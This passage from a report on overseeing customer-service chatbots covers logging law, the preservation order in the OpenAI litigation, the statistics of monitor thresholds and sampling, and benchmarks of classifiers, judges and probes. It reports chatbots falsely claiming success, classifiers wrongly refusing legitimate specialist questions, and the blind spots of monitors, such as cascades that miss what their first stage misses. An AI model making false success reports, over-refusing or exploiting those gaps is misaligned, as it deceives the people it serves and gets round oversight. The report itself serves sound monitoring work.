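Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26(6), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*) must each keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Because the duty covers only the logs each company controls, possibly neither company has the complete record when a bank's chatbot runs on another company's model.

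Six months is short, and Mahale contrasts it with the ten years for which providers must keep a system's technical documentation. An investigator in the third year could read how the system was supposed to work but might find no record of how it handled a particular applicant.

These duties start on the same delayed dates as Article 14. But on Mahale's reading, Article 86 has given people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems since 2 August 2026. For the roughly 16 months until the logging duties begin, a bank may therefore have to explain a refusal even though the AI Act does not yet require it to keep the log that would support the explanation. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it need not cover how the system arrived at its output.

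A log can also comply with Article 12 and be of little use to a reviewer. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still fail to support the human oversight that Article 14 demands. Thousands of timestamps won't show whether a case worker could have spotted a mistake. The shop's returns chatbot is not high-risk, so these articles don't require the shop to keep the record that Osei used. Elsewhere, regulators make logging a condition of individual permissions. Utah, for example, requires logs and monthly reports from its prescription pilots.

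### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

If the customer explained that the coat no longer fits because of cancer treatment, Osei doesn't need that sentence. The GDPR lets an organisation hold only the personal data its purpose requires (data minimisation), and only for as long as necessary. People can ask for deletion, but an organisation may refuse where it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. The AI Act's six-month minimum for deployers to keep logs doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

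One response is to remove sensitive details before storage, as the logging platform in *Traccia* (2026) does. This protects customers if the log leaks, but it can also remove evidence, for example that the chatbot treated someone differently because they had mentioned an illness.

A deployer can instead delete the conversation after a few months and keep the policy version, dates, rule and outcome for as long as the customer can challenge the decision. It can also store a hash of the conversation, which is a short code computed from the text. Any change to the text produces a different code, so the hash can confirm that the customer's saved copy is genuine, but it can't restore a deleted conversation. Only named investigators should be able to open the full text, and the system should record each time they do. These limits also affect how freely people talk to a chatbot they know somebody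 may be monitoring.

A court can override a company's deletion policy. In 2025, the *New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence from ChatGPT's output. On 13 May, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, denied the company's request to reconsider.

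OpenAI normally deletes chats within 30 days of a user removing them. The order overrode that policy for users of the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions and for most business customers connecting through its programming interface, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose conversations OpenAI never stores. Zero retention keeps conversations from the publishers' lawyers, but it also leaves OpenAI with no record for anyone investigating a wrong decision, so a deployer that chooses it has to keep its own decision log.

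OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025 under a settlement of the dispute over logs. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the earlier data, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and continue preserving output from certain accounts.

The publishers then obtained some of the logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 a district judge upheld an order to hand over 20 million anonymised logs. In March the magistrate judge added another 88 million. CADE Project's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case* (2026) says the publishers asked for sanctions in July, alleging that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations or made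 them unsearchable. OpenAI denies violating the order.

This litigation showed that a dispute between other parties can keep people's chats in storage after they have deleted them. None of it concerned a refund or a loan, but a deployer deciding what to log should still assume that a court may one day demand the logs.

### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Some analysis does not require staff to read individual conversations. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an influential method. A language model first summarises each conversation, instructed to leave out identifying details. Software then represents the meaning of each summary as a list of numbers and uses these lists to group similar summaries. A model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, checks the descriptions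 for private information, and arranges the remaining groups into broader themes. Staff see the themes, descriptions and counts.

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions and on the minimum group size. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) sought a firmer guarantee in *Urania*, which uses differential privacy to mathematically limit how much any one conversation can affect the published result. Their system adds random noise when it forms groups and writes each description from shared keywords instead of the conversations. The results are less detailed, especially for small groups.

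The shop could use such a system to discover a problem nobody had thought to look for, such as a growing group of customers who object to a 30-day limit. It would have to choose carefully what the summaries include. If they all read "customer asks about a return, chatbot explains the policy", the system would group wrong answers with right ones. Asking the model to extract the time limit the chatbot quoted would separate the 30-day answers from the 60-day ones.

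The analysis can't get the £90 back. It runs on batches of past conversations, so it comes too late to stop a refusal, and it removes the names and order numbers the shop would need to find the customer. A mistake that affects only one or two people may be lost when the smallest groups are removed. The shop could link each group back to its accounts, but staff would then see more than aggregates, and the analysis would need the same access controls as the decision log.

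## Theory: when to flag, when to escalate and how much to sample

The shop's log shows a monitor score of 0.08 for the coat conversation and a threshold of 0.70, so nobody read the conversation until the customer complained. A lower threshold might have caught the refusal, but it would also have sent reviewers many correct answers. Fairly simple mathematics can help a deployer choose a threshold, decide which cases a reviewer should read, and judge what to conclude from a sample with no errors.

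### What a flag is worth

A monitor's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found that monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is the share of all conversations that are harmful.

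Suppose a chatbot holds 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. A monitor with a sensitivity of 90% flags 900 of the harmful conversations and misses 100. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990 false alarms. Reviewers therefore receive 10,890 flags, and only about 8% of them are correct.

Bayes' rule gives the precision for any combination of rates:

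precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the chance that a randomly chosen conversation is harmful and the monitor flags it. The denominator adds the chance that the conversation is harmless and the monitor flags it. In the example, the fraction is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 0.083.

Better sensitivity would barely change this result, since even a monitor that missed nothing would reach a precision of only 9%. Raising the specificity to 99.9% cuts the false alarms to 999 and lifts precision to about 47%. When harm is rare, nearly all the flags come from the harmless majority, so a small change in how often the monitor flags harmless cases has the largest effect on precision.

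Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy. To avoid it, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict misbehaviour, calculates precision at a base rate of 8%. That is the rate of malicious requests from users, which the paper uses as the closest available proxy for the rate of misbehaviour. *StepShield* (2026) does a similar calculation for software agents. Its best monitor caught 95.4% of bad runs and raised false alarms on 5.6% of good ones, so at a base rate of 8.1% about 60% of its flags would be correct. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.1%, fewer than 2% would be.

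A specificity of 99% is plausible for some monitors, but small tests can't establish it. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 1.04%, or two false alarms in 193 error-free chains of reasoning. A monitor with a true rate of 3% would raise two or fewer false alarms in a test of that size about 7% of the time. In the example, a rate of 3% would mean almost 30,000 false alarms and a precision of 3%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends converting a monitor's error rates, before adopting it, into the number of cases people will have to read.

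Now suppose people read all 10,890 flags. Of the flagged conversations, they correctly confirm 80% of the harmful ones and mistakenly confirm 5% of the harmless ones. That gives 720 harmful conversations and about 500 harmless ones, so precision rises from 8% to 59%. But they also dismiss 180 harmful conversations, on top of the 100 the monitor missed, so the combined sensitivity falls to 72%. At five minutes per flag, the reading takes about 908 hours.

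Even this may be optimistic, because the harmless conversations that reach reviewers are the ones the monitor wrongly flagged, and these may be harder to judge than ordinary ones. We therefore can't assume that a reviewer's error rate will be the same at the second stage as on ordinary conversations.

### When a case is worth escalating

Whether 908 hours of reading is worthwhile depends on how much harm the reviewers prevent. Let p be the probability that the chatbot's decision is wrong, H the harm if the error is not corrected, r the probability that a reviewer catches the error, and C the cost of the review.

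Without a review, the expected loss is p × H. With a review, someone pays C, and there is still an expected loss of p × (1 − r) × H from errors the reviewer overlooks. Review is worth its cost when

C + p(1 − r)H < pH, which simplifies to p > C ÷ (rH).

If a review costs 5, an error does 1,000 worth of harm and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the threshold is 5 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000), or 0.625%. A case is worth reviewing if the chatbot gets more than 1 in 160 such cases wrong.

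This threshold is low. If each harmful conversation in the earlier example costs 1,000, a flagged conversation with an 8% chance of being harmful is well above it. Reviewers should therefore read every flagged conversation, even though more than nine in ten are false alarms. A precision of 8% may be acceptable when the harm is large and review costs little. Unflagged conversations each have only about a one in 9,900 chance of being harmful, which is far too low to justify reading them all.

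For the £90 coat, if a review costs £5 and the catch rate is the same, the threshold for review is about 7%. If the monitor's score of 0.08 meant an 8% chance of error, the shop should have sent the refusal to a reviewer, and its threshold of 0.70 was about ten times too high.

The shop may calculate differently, because the customer bears the £90 loss. If only one wronged customer in ten complains and gets the money back, a mistaken refusal costs the shop £9 on average. Its threshold is then 69%, almost exactly the one it chose. The formula doesn't determine whose losses a deployer should count, and a company that counts only its own will review far too little from its customers' point of view.

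The formula also assumes that reviews do no harm. Suppose a reviewer wrongly overturns 5% of correct decisions, and each mistake costs 100. This adds about 5 to the expected cost of each review and roughly doubles the threshold, to 1.24%. The added cost could be much higher when escalation means freezing an account or sending somebody to a user's home.

If a system acts on a flag without human review, a false alarm can spoil a correct answer. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculates the "break-even precision" a monitor needs for the answers it corrects to outweigh those it spoils. This precision varied considerably between the models tested, so a monitor precise enough to intervene in one chatbot might do more harm than good in another.

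### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer is much older than chatbots. In a study of machines that read printed characters, Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. A machine could then reject an unclear character when, under those weights, guessing would be worse on average than rejecting it.

Chow's rule assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and a smaller penalty, c, to a rejection, which means declining to answer. The machine should reject a case when its chance of being wrong exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with c at 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and otherwise rejects the case. The method requires only which side of each limit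 the probability falls on, so true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer.

The escalation formula reduces to Chow's rule if H is 1 and the reviewer never misses an error. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version in which the cost of escalation varies by case. This would suit a deployer whose reviewers spend two minutes on a refund and 20 on a question about medicines.

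Reviewers miss some kinds of errors more than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer", in which a system considers the reviewer's skill as well as the model's uncertainty. Its example is a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under a reject option, the model would pass such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

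Madras and colleagues also prove that the reject option is a special case of learning to defer, in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every case. In the escalation formula, learning to defer means letting r vary from case to case. Suppose a refund specialist catches 80% of refund errors but only 10% of errors about medicines. With C at 5 and H at 1,000, the threshold for sending this person a medicines question is 5%, eight times the threshold for a refund question. It would be better to send the medicines question to a pharmacist. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews later research on systems that choose among several experts.

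A deployer can apply this only if it knows how often its reviewers are wrong about each kind of case, and few will have such records. Madras and colleagues also had trouble obtaining real decision data, and used partly artificial data with simulated decision-makers.

### When reviewers run out of time

The cost rule assumes that the team can review any number of flags at a fixed price per review. Suppose the 10,890 flags arrive over a 30-day month, about 363 a day, and the team can read 200 a day. Under the rule, the team should still read all of them, but 163 a day will go unread.

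The team then has to rank cases by the harm a minute of review is expected to prevent, which is p × r × H divided by the minutes needed. For example, a question about medicines might have a 2% chance of an error that would do 10,000 units of harm. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors and needs five minutes, the review prevents 32 units of harm per minute. At the same catch rate, a two-minute review of a disputed fee with a 30% chance of an error that would do 100 units of harm prevents 12 per minute. A team that ranked cases only by the probability of error would review the disputed fee first.

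A fixed threshold works badly when the number of flags or reviewers changes from day to day. Lykouris and Weng (2024) study this problem for social media in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Facebook, for example, had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in spring 2023. Their method sends a post to review if the expected loss from leaving it to the software exceeds the delay it would cause for other posts. When the queue is long, a post has to be more doubtful or more harmful to be sent to review.

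*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar rule for language models. In its main experiments, an error carries a penalty of 1, a review carries a penalty of 0.25, and each waiting case adds 0.03 per round. The experts finish a case in 35% of rounds. Without waiting, an answer would be worth reviewing if its chance of being wrong exceeded 25%. Under the paper's formula, the queue raises this threshold to at least 31%, and further as cases pile up.

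Queues form even when a team has enough reviewers on average, because flags arrive in bursts. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and one reviewer who takes five minutes per case on average, the average wait is 20 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 45 minutes at 90% and 95 minutes at 95%. Cases therefore wait much longer when a manager keeps reviewers almost fully occupied, even though this may seem efficient.

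When urgent and routine cases share a queue, lowering the threshold for flagging can increase harm, because the additional false alarms delay the cases that can't wait. If a message from a person in crisis arrives behind 40 disputed refunds, a lone reviewer working in order won't open it for 200 minutes. By then the chance of preventing the harm may be close to zero, however good the reviewer is.

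A separate queue for urgent cases helps, but it makes everyone else wait longer. It also depends on the monitor detecting urgency. A crisis misclassified as a billing question will still wait in the ordinary queue.

Both queueing papers assume that a reviewer always gives the right answer, while much of the research on learning to defer ignores queues. In practice, workload affects accuracy because tired reviewers miss more. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the reviewer's accuracy change with the number of cases already handled and sets upper and lower limits on the workload. A reviewer who reads 400 flags a day instead of 200 could catch fewer errors if r falls by more than half.

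Review capacity also limits what a deployer can learn, because only reviewed cases show whether the chatbot was right. Saketos and colleagues note that a system can become overconfident about a group of answers, stop sending them to experts, and so lose the feedback that would correct it. Their method makes pessimistic assumptions about groups with few completed reviews, so more of their answers go to experts early on. Lykouris and Weng prioritize some posts because the labels will improve later decisions, but allow only one such post in the queue at a time.

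### How much a clean sample proves

A deployer can also learn about cases nobody flagged by reading a random sample. Suppose a reviewer reads n decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is q, the chance of this happening is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

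This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment is harmless. The rule gives a 95% upper bound. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6 ÷ n.

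| Decisions reviewed, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors this still allows per 1,000,000 decisions | Chance of seeing at least one case of a harm with a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 63% |

The same calculation applies to review quotas such as those in Utah's prescription pilots. A chatbot that passes 250 reviews without an error may still be wrong about once in 84 decisions. One error raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7 ÷ n for n reviews.

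These bounds hold only if the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the bound after 1,000 clean reviews rises from 0.3% to 0.375%. The sample also has to be random and the cases independent. If all 250 decisions come from one quiet morning, or from a version of the chatbot the deployer has since replaced, they are weak evidence about current decisions.

Small groups need their own calculation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which covers drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups by age or sex. If reviewers find no errors in 1,000 conversations, 40 of them in Spanish, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.3% overall but 7.5% for the Spanish conversations.

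### Finding rare and severe harm

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare cases of severe harm. If ten conversations in a million end in severe harm, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of them. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to read 300,000 conversations without finding a case, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

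Risk-weighted sampling assigns more of the reviews to conversations where harm is likely. Suppose 20,000 of the million conversations concern medicines, debt or threats, and eight of the ten severe cases are among them. If reviewers read 900 of these conversations and 100 of the other 980,000, the chance of finding at least one severe case rises from 1% to about 31% without any additional reading.

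The raw error rate in such a sample is misleading because the sample heavily overrepresents high-risk conversations. Suppose reviewers find ordinary errors in 18 of the 900 high-risk conversations (2%) and one of the other 100 (1%). The raw rate is 1.9%. But high-risk conversations make up only 2% of the total, so the estimated error rate across all conversations is 0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 1%, or 1.02%. This estimate is very uncertain because nearly all of it rests on a single error in the smaller sample.

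*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends this weighting and adds that the unflagged sample should include types of cases where the monitor is likely to fail. Deployers should still take part of the sample at random, since they can't assign extra reviews to a danger they haven't thought of. The coat refusal had a low score and was about a routine subject, so most risk-spotting schemes would have put it in the group that reviewers rarely read.

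*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that, for some decisions, a system may never handle enough cases for any sample to show that a rare, severe failure is acceptably unlikely. It recommends permanent human approval for actions that risk such a failure, no matter how many routine cases have succeeded.

### Where the models break

All these formulas treat the monitor's score as a probability, but a score of 0.08 may not mean an 8% chance of error. Scores are calibrated if they match actual error rates, so that, for example, about 8% of cases scored 0.08 are errors. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, explain that Chow's rule requires true probabilities and is unsuitable when the scores are only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes separate thresholds for different classes of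 case to reduce the harm from errors in the estimated probabilities.

Experiments by Saketos and colleagues show that the consistency of a model's answers can overstate their accuracy. They asked small language models each question 20 times and counted how often the answers agreed. On a set of medical exam questions, when all 20 answers matched, one model was right only 79% of the time and another 68%. A method that treated the rate of agreement as the probability of being right incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best method that learned from expert reviews.

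A deployer can instead set the threshold using cases with known answers. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tests methods that use such cases to keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit. Most of the methods stayed within the limit on mathematical problems, though one exceeded it with one of the models. Limiting false alarms doesn't limit misses, and the false-alarm rate may exceed the limit when new conversations differ from those used to set the threshold.

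Another common mistake is to multiply error rates as though the chatbot and the monitor failed independently. If each misses 10% of a certain kind of problem, both will miss the same 1% if their failures are independent, but as many as 10% if they share a language model or an outdated document. A monitor that had been given the coat shop's old 30-day policy would have confirmed the refusal, so its agreement would not have been evidence that the refusal was correct. The 20 identical answers are a milder example of this problem, because they all came from one model with the same gaps in its knowledge.

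Some harms can't be given a defensible numerical value. The threshold of 0.625% assumes a harm of 1,000. At 100,000 it falls to 0.00625%, and if a death counts as infinitely bad, every case needs review and the queue becomes unmanageable. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) observes that the harm from each kind of error is usually unknown in practice. Hendrickx and colleagues describe methods that don't require a value for each error and instead set a maximum error rate or a maximum share of cases to hand over. These limits still involve a value judgement, but a regulator or the public can debate "no more than one wrong refusal in 1,000" more easily than a number for the harm of a missed heart attack.

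Use also changes over time. If a wave of fraud raises the share of harmful conversations from 0.1% to 0.5%, the monitor from the first example produces 14,450 flags instead of 10,890, and its precision rises from 8% to 31%. If the share falls to 0.01%, precision drops below 1%. The monitor is equally accurate in all three situations, so a change in precision alone doesn't show that the monitor has become better or worse.

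New kinds of conversation are harder to monitor because the monitor's error rates may change too. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish between rejecting a case because it is ambiguous and rejecting it because it is unlike the training data. A model can be confident and wrong about an unfamiliar case, so a low risk score is weak evidence that the case is safe. A shop that starts selling medicines through its returns chatbot would need a separate check for unfamiliar requests, new test cases, and a fresh sample that doesn't count earlier clean reviews.

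## Tests of automated monitors

The monitor that gave the coat refusal a score of 0.08 could have been any of several very different programs. A program that simply compared dates would have caught the error with very little computation if it had the current returns policy, while some far more sophisticated monitors would probably have missed it.

### Four kinds of monitor

A keyword check searches messages for listed words or patterns, such as "lawyer" or "overdose". A rule check compares facts. For example, it can count the days since purchase and raise an alarm if the chatbot refuses a return within 60 days. Both are fast and easy to explain, but they detect only what someone has specified in advance.

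Rules work best on structured data. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* describes a support assistant at Airbnb that can offer an action, such as a cancellation, only if the company's software has approved that action for the current turn. In about 1,000 replayed turns, the older assistant referred to invented actions 2.14% of the time, and the new one, which has this check, never did. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports that a rule-based monitor raised no false alarms in 50 harmless dialogues for each case study. The case studies included a shopping assistant and a financial assistant. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate in each case study could be as high as about 6%.

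Free text is harder to monitor. The pattern-based guard in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) had a precision of 0.733 and caught 0.688 of the violations in 29 drafts, which works out at 11 violations caught, five missed and four false alarms. The researchers had written 11 of the drafts specifically to evade the patterns, and they warn that the figures don't predict error rates on real traffic.

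A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to score new text, so it can recognise a threat even if nobody listed its exact wording in advance. Anthropic, for example, writes rules for what its chatbot Claude may and may not help with, and generates training examples from them. One classifier then screens users' messages and another screens Claude's replies, as *Exstill* (2026) explains in an overview of how large AI companies screen traffic.

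A language-model judge is a general language model that scores a conversation against a rubric, a written description of each kind of harm and what counts as mild or severe. It can read a long conversation together with the returns policy and the order, and a deployer can change the rubric without training a model. It can also give reasons for its scores, though, like the chatbot's own explanation, these may not be the real ones. The main drawback is cost, since checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the chatbot, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

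Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested a cheaper alternative. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. A probe is a small program that turns these activations into a risk score. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results for each word or part of a word, and averages these sums over the whole text. The chatbot computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. In detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, the best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

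Averaging works poorly in long conversations, because an alarming 20-word passage in a 2,000-word conversation makes up only 1% of the average. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long texts with probes that rely on the highest-scoring parts. *GateWatch* (2026) notes that the most accurate probes have no readable rule, so a reviewer may receive a score without a reason. A shop that rents its model over the internet usually can't read the activations, so it depends on the provider to run the probe.

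*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested probes for detecting conversations in which an error could seriously harm the user. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models. A deployer could use them to send questions about medicines or debt to a more careful check, but they wouldn't show whether the chatbot had answered correctly.

| Monitor | What it examines | Delay | Running cost | Would it catch the coat refusal? |
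|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword or rule check | Listed words, or facts such as dates and amounts | Almost none | Very low | Yes, if the rule uses the 60-day term |
| Trained classifier | The text of a message, a reply or both | Short | From about 1% to 24% extra computing in Anthropic's systems | Unlikely, unless it learned from wrong refusals |
| Language-model judge | The conversation and any documents it receives | Longest; may finish after the reply | Can double the cost | Yes, if it receives the order and the current policy |
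| Probe | The chatbot's activations | Almost none | Lowest of the methods that interpret language | Unlikely, because the chatbot itself had the old policy |

Customers won't wait long for a reply, which limits how much a deployer can check before sending it. At Airbnb, the checks and the formatting of the reply together took a median of 0.73 seconds, while a complete reply took a median of 4.79 seconds. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select cases for a slower monitor that reasons about each one. OpenAI sometimes runs the slower monitor separately from the conversation, and a user could then read a harmful reply before the check has finished.

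A cascade combines a cheap monitor with an expensive one. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the cheap monitor is a probe with two thresholds. It passes every case that scores below the lower threshold, flags every case above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. With about 8% of cases going to the language model, the cascade made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the margin of uncertainty was wide. A similar cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as using the language model on every case.

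Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a cascade now in use, in which a probe screens all of Claude's traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, United Nations University's summary of the system. In any cascade, the stronger monitor can't catch what the first one misses, because it receives only flagged exchanges. If the coat refusal scored 0.08 at the first stage and wasn't flagged, it would never reach the second stage, even if the judge there were perfect.

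### Error rates and costs in production

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers let through 4.4% of 10,000 synthetic prompts designed to get round Claude's safeguards, compared with 86% without the classifiers. The system needed 23.7% more computing, and refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the rise in refusals as not statistically significant, but a rise of that size would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million harmless requests.

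The 2026 cascade refused 0.05% of harmless requests over a month and required roughly 1% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the cascade, also reports a 40-fold cut in computing compared with the paper's own baseline classifier, not with the system Anthropic used in 2025.

Anthropic measured false alarms on real traffic but misses on prompts that the testers had generated, so a deployer can't simply combine the two rates with Bayes' rule to calculate the monitor's precision. Measuring misses on real traffic is much harder, because someone would have to find the harmful exchanges that the monitor missed.

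Some users can also face a high false-alarm rate even when the average is low. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false alarms on 1.50% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but on 26.05% of those in a harder, specialist test. A chemist with legitimate questions could have about one in four blocked, with little change in the overall refusal rate. Larger classifiers did better on the specialist questions. A deployer whose monitor covers medicines or debt would want a separate false-alarm rate for those subjects, because the people who ask about them may get most of the false alarms.

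OpenAI has added a check for misaligned behaviour that runs whenever its GPT-6 Astra model uses tools on customers' behalf. It says the check takes significant computing power.

A false report of success is closer to the everyday work of a service chatbot. One possible example is the Facebook bot that gave out a case number for a ticket it may never have filed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for such reports in a benchmark of simulated service tasks. It compared a simple classifier, based largely on which words appear in the record, with language-model judges. When each could flag 10% of the runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes. The best judge, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught 13%, compared with the 10% that flagging runs at random would have caught.

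The classifier was also more than 3,000 times faster. Half of its flags were false alarms, which implies that about 7% of all runs were false successes and that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest. The classifier may have benefited from training on runs from the same benchmark, and a deployer with different tasks would have to collect new examples. The judge caught some cases that the classifier missed, so a deployer who replaced the judge entirely would miss those cases.

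### The assistant that failed its risk gate

Airbnb's study is one of the few to describe how a company monitors an ordinary customer assistant before release. The older assistant used a single model to decide what to do and write the reply. The new one uses a large model to make the decisions and a smaller one to write the reply. Airbnb replayed real customer requests through both assistants, but customers saw only the older one's replies.

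Five classifiers then looked for risky replies. Each first identifies the general category, then narrows it to a specific task, and finally scores the reply for particular errors using prompts that contain company policy. Airbnb calibrated the classifiers on labels from subject experts.

| Risk category | Older assistant: share flagged (95% interval) | New assistant: share flagged (95% interval) |
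|---|---|---|
| Cancellation or refund | 7.6% (6.7–8.7) | 8.4% (7.3–9.6) |
| General | 4.0% (3.3–4.8) | 4.1% (3.3–4.9) |
| False promise | 1.2% (0.8–1.7) | 1.2% (0.8–1.7) |
| Tax | 1.0% (0.7–1.4) | 0.9% (0.6–1.4) |
| Medical records | 0.0% (0.0–0.2) | 0.1% (0.0–0.3) |

None of the differences is statistically reliable, but this doesn't prove that the new assistant is equally safe, because the figures could also fit a real rise of about two percentage points in risky refund replies. A flagged reply also isn't necessarily a wrong decision. If the refund classifier wrongly flagged 4% of harmless replies, nearly half of the 8.4% flagged would be false alarms. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* leaves validating its evaluators to companion work, so readers can't correct for false alarms.

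Twenty-eight human annotators separately reviewed the new assistant, making 2,335 judgements on 1,173 conversations. For wider release, Airbnb required at least 90% of answers to be correct and at least 75% to be grounded, meaning that the sources supported them. The development version that Airbnb held back had passed both checks but failed the risk test.

The two results are compatible because an average counts all errors equally. An assistant that is right 90% of the time gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000, and how serious those are depends greatly on whether they concern check-in times or refunds. The reviewers mainly found misread requests, missed reasons to escalate, and details the assistant had made up to fill a gap.

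A small live trial compared the older assistant, used by 1,328 customers, with the new one, used by 1,346. Replies offering to connect the customer to a person fell from 9.56% with the older assistant to 2.49% with the new one, but actual transfers to staff hardly changed, at 8.56% and 8.20%. A monitor that counted only the offers would have wrongly reported a large drop in access to staff.

### How well a judge agrees with doctors

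Harm to someone's mental health is partly a matter of judgement, whereas refund errors usually have a right answer. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language-model judge could assess such harm. In 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots, each up to ten turns long, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played users with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan. It was instructed to draw out unsafe replies.

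The judge's rubric is almost 5,000 words long. It covers 39 behaviours, 13 of them specific to mental health, including reinforcing false beliefs, encouraging dependence and failing to respond properly to self-harm. The judge scores each behaviour from 1 to 10 and has to quote the passages that support each score.

Twenty-seven doctors then rated 375 of the exchanges without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation between a doctor's rating and the judge's was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between two doctors' ratings of the same exchange was 0.41. The judge therefore agreed with a doctor at least as well as another doctor did, but doctors agreed only weakly with each other. If a deployer sent every exchange scoring 7 or more to a reviewer, many reviewers would disagree about which exchanges deserve a 7.

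Few of the doctors were known to be specialists in the subject. Ten gave a specialty or described themselves as non-specialists, and none of the ten was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team agreed with the judge more closely about whole conversations, but he had helped design the test.

Two language models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed with each other far more closely (a correlation of 0.91). They were scoring whole conversations, which is easier than scoring single exchanges, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, a deployer shouldn't treat a second model's agreement as proof that the first is right. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that judges gave replies from their own model lower risk scores than other judges did, but found no general leniency towards other models from the same company. A deployer can avoid this by using a different model as the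 judge.

The judge scored each exchange without seeing the earlier conversation, so the rise in risk over a conversation reflects worse replies rather than the effect of earlier exchanges on the judge's scores. But this method can't detect a reply that is harmful only because of what came before.

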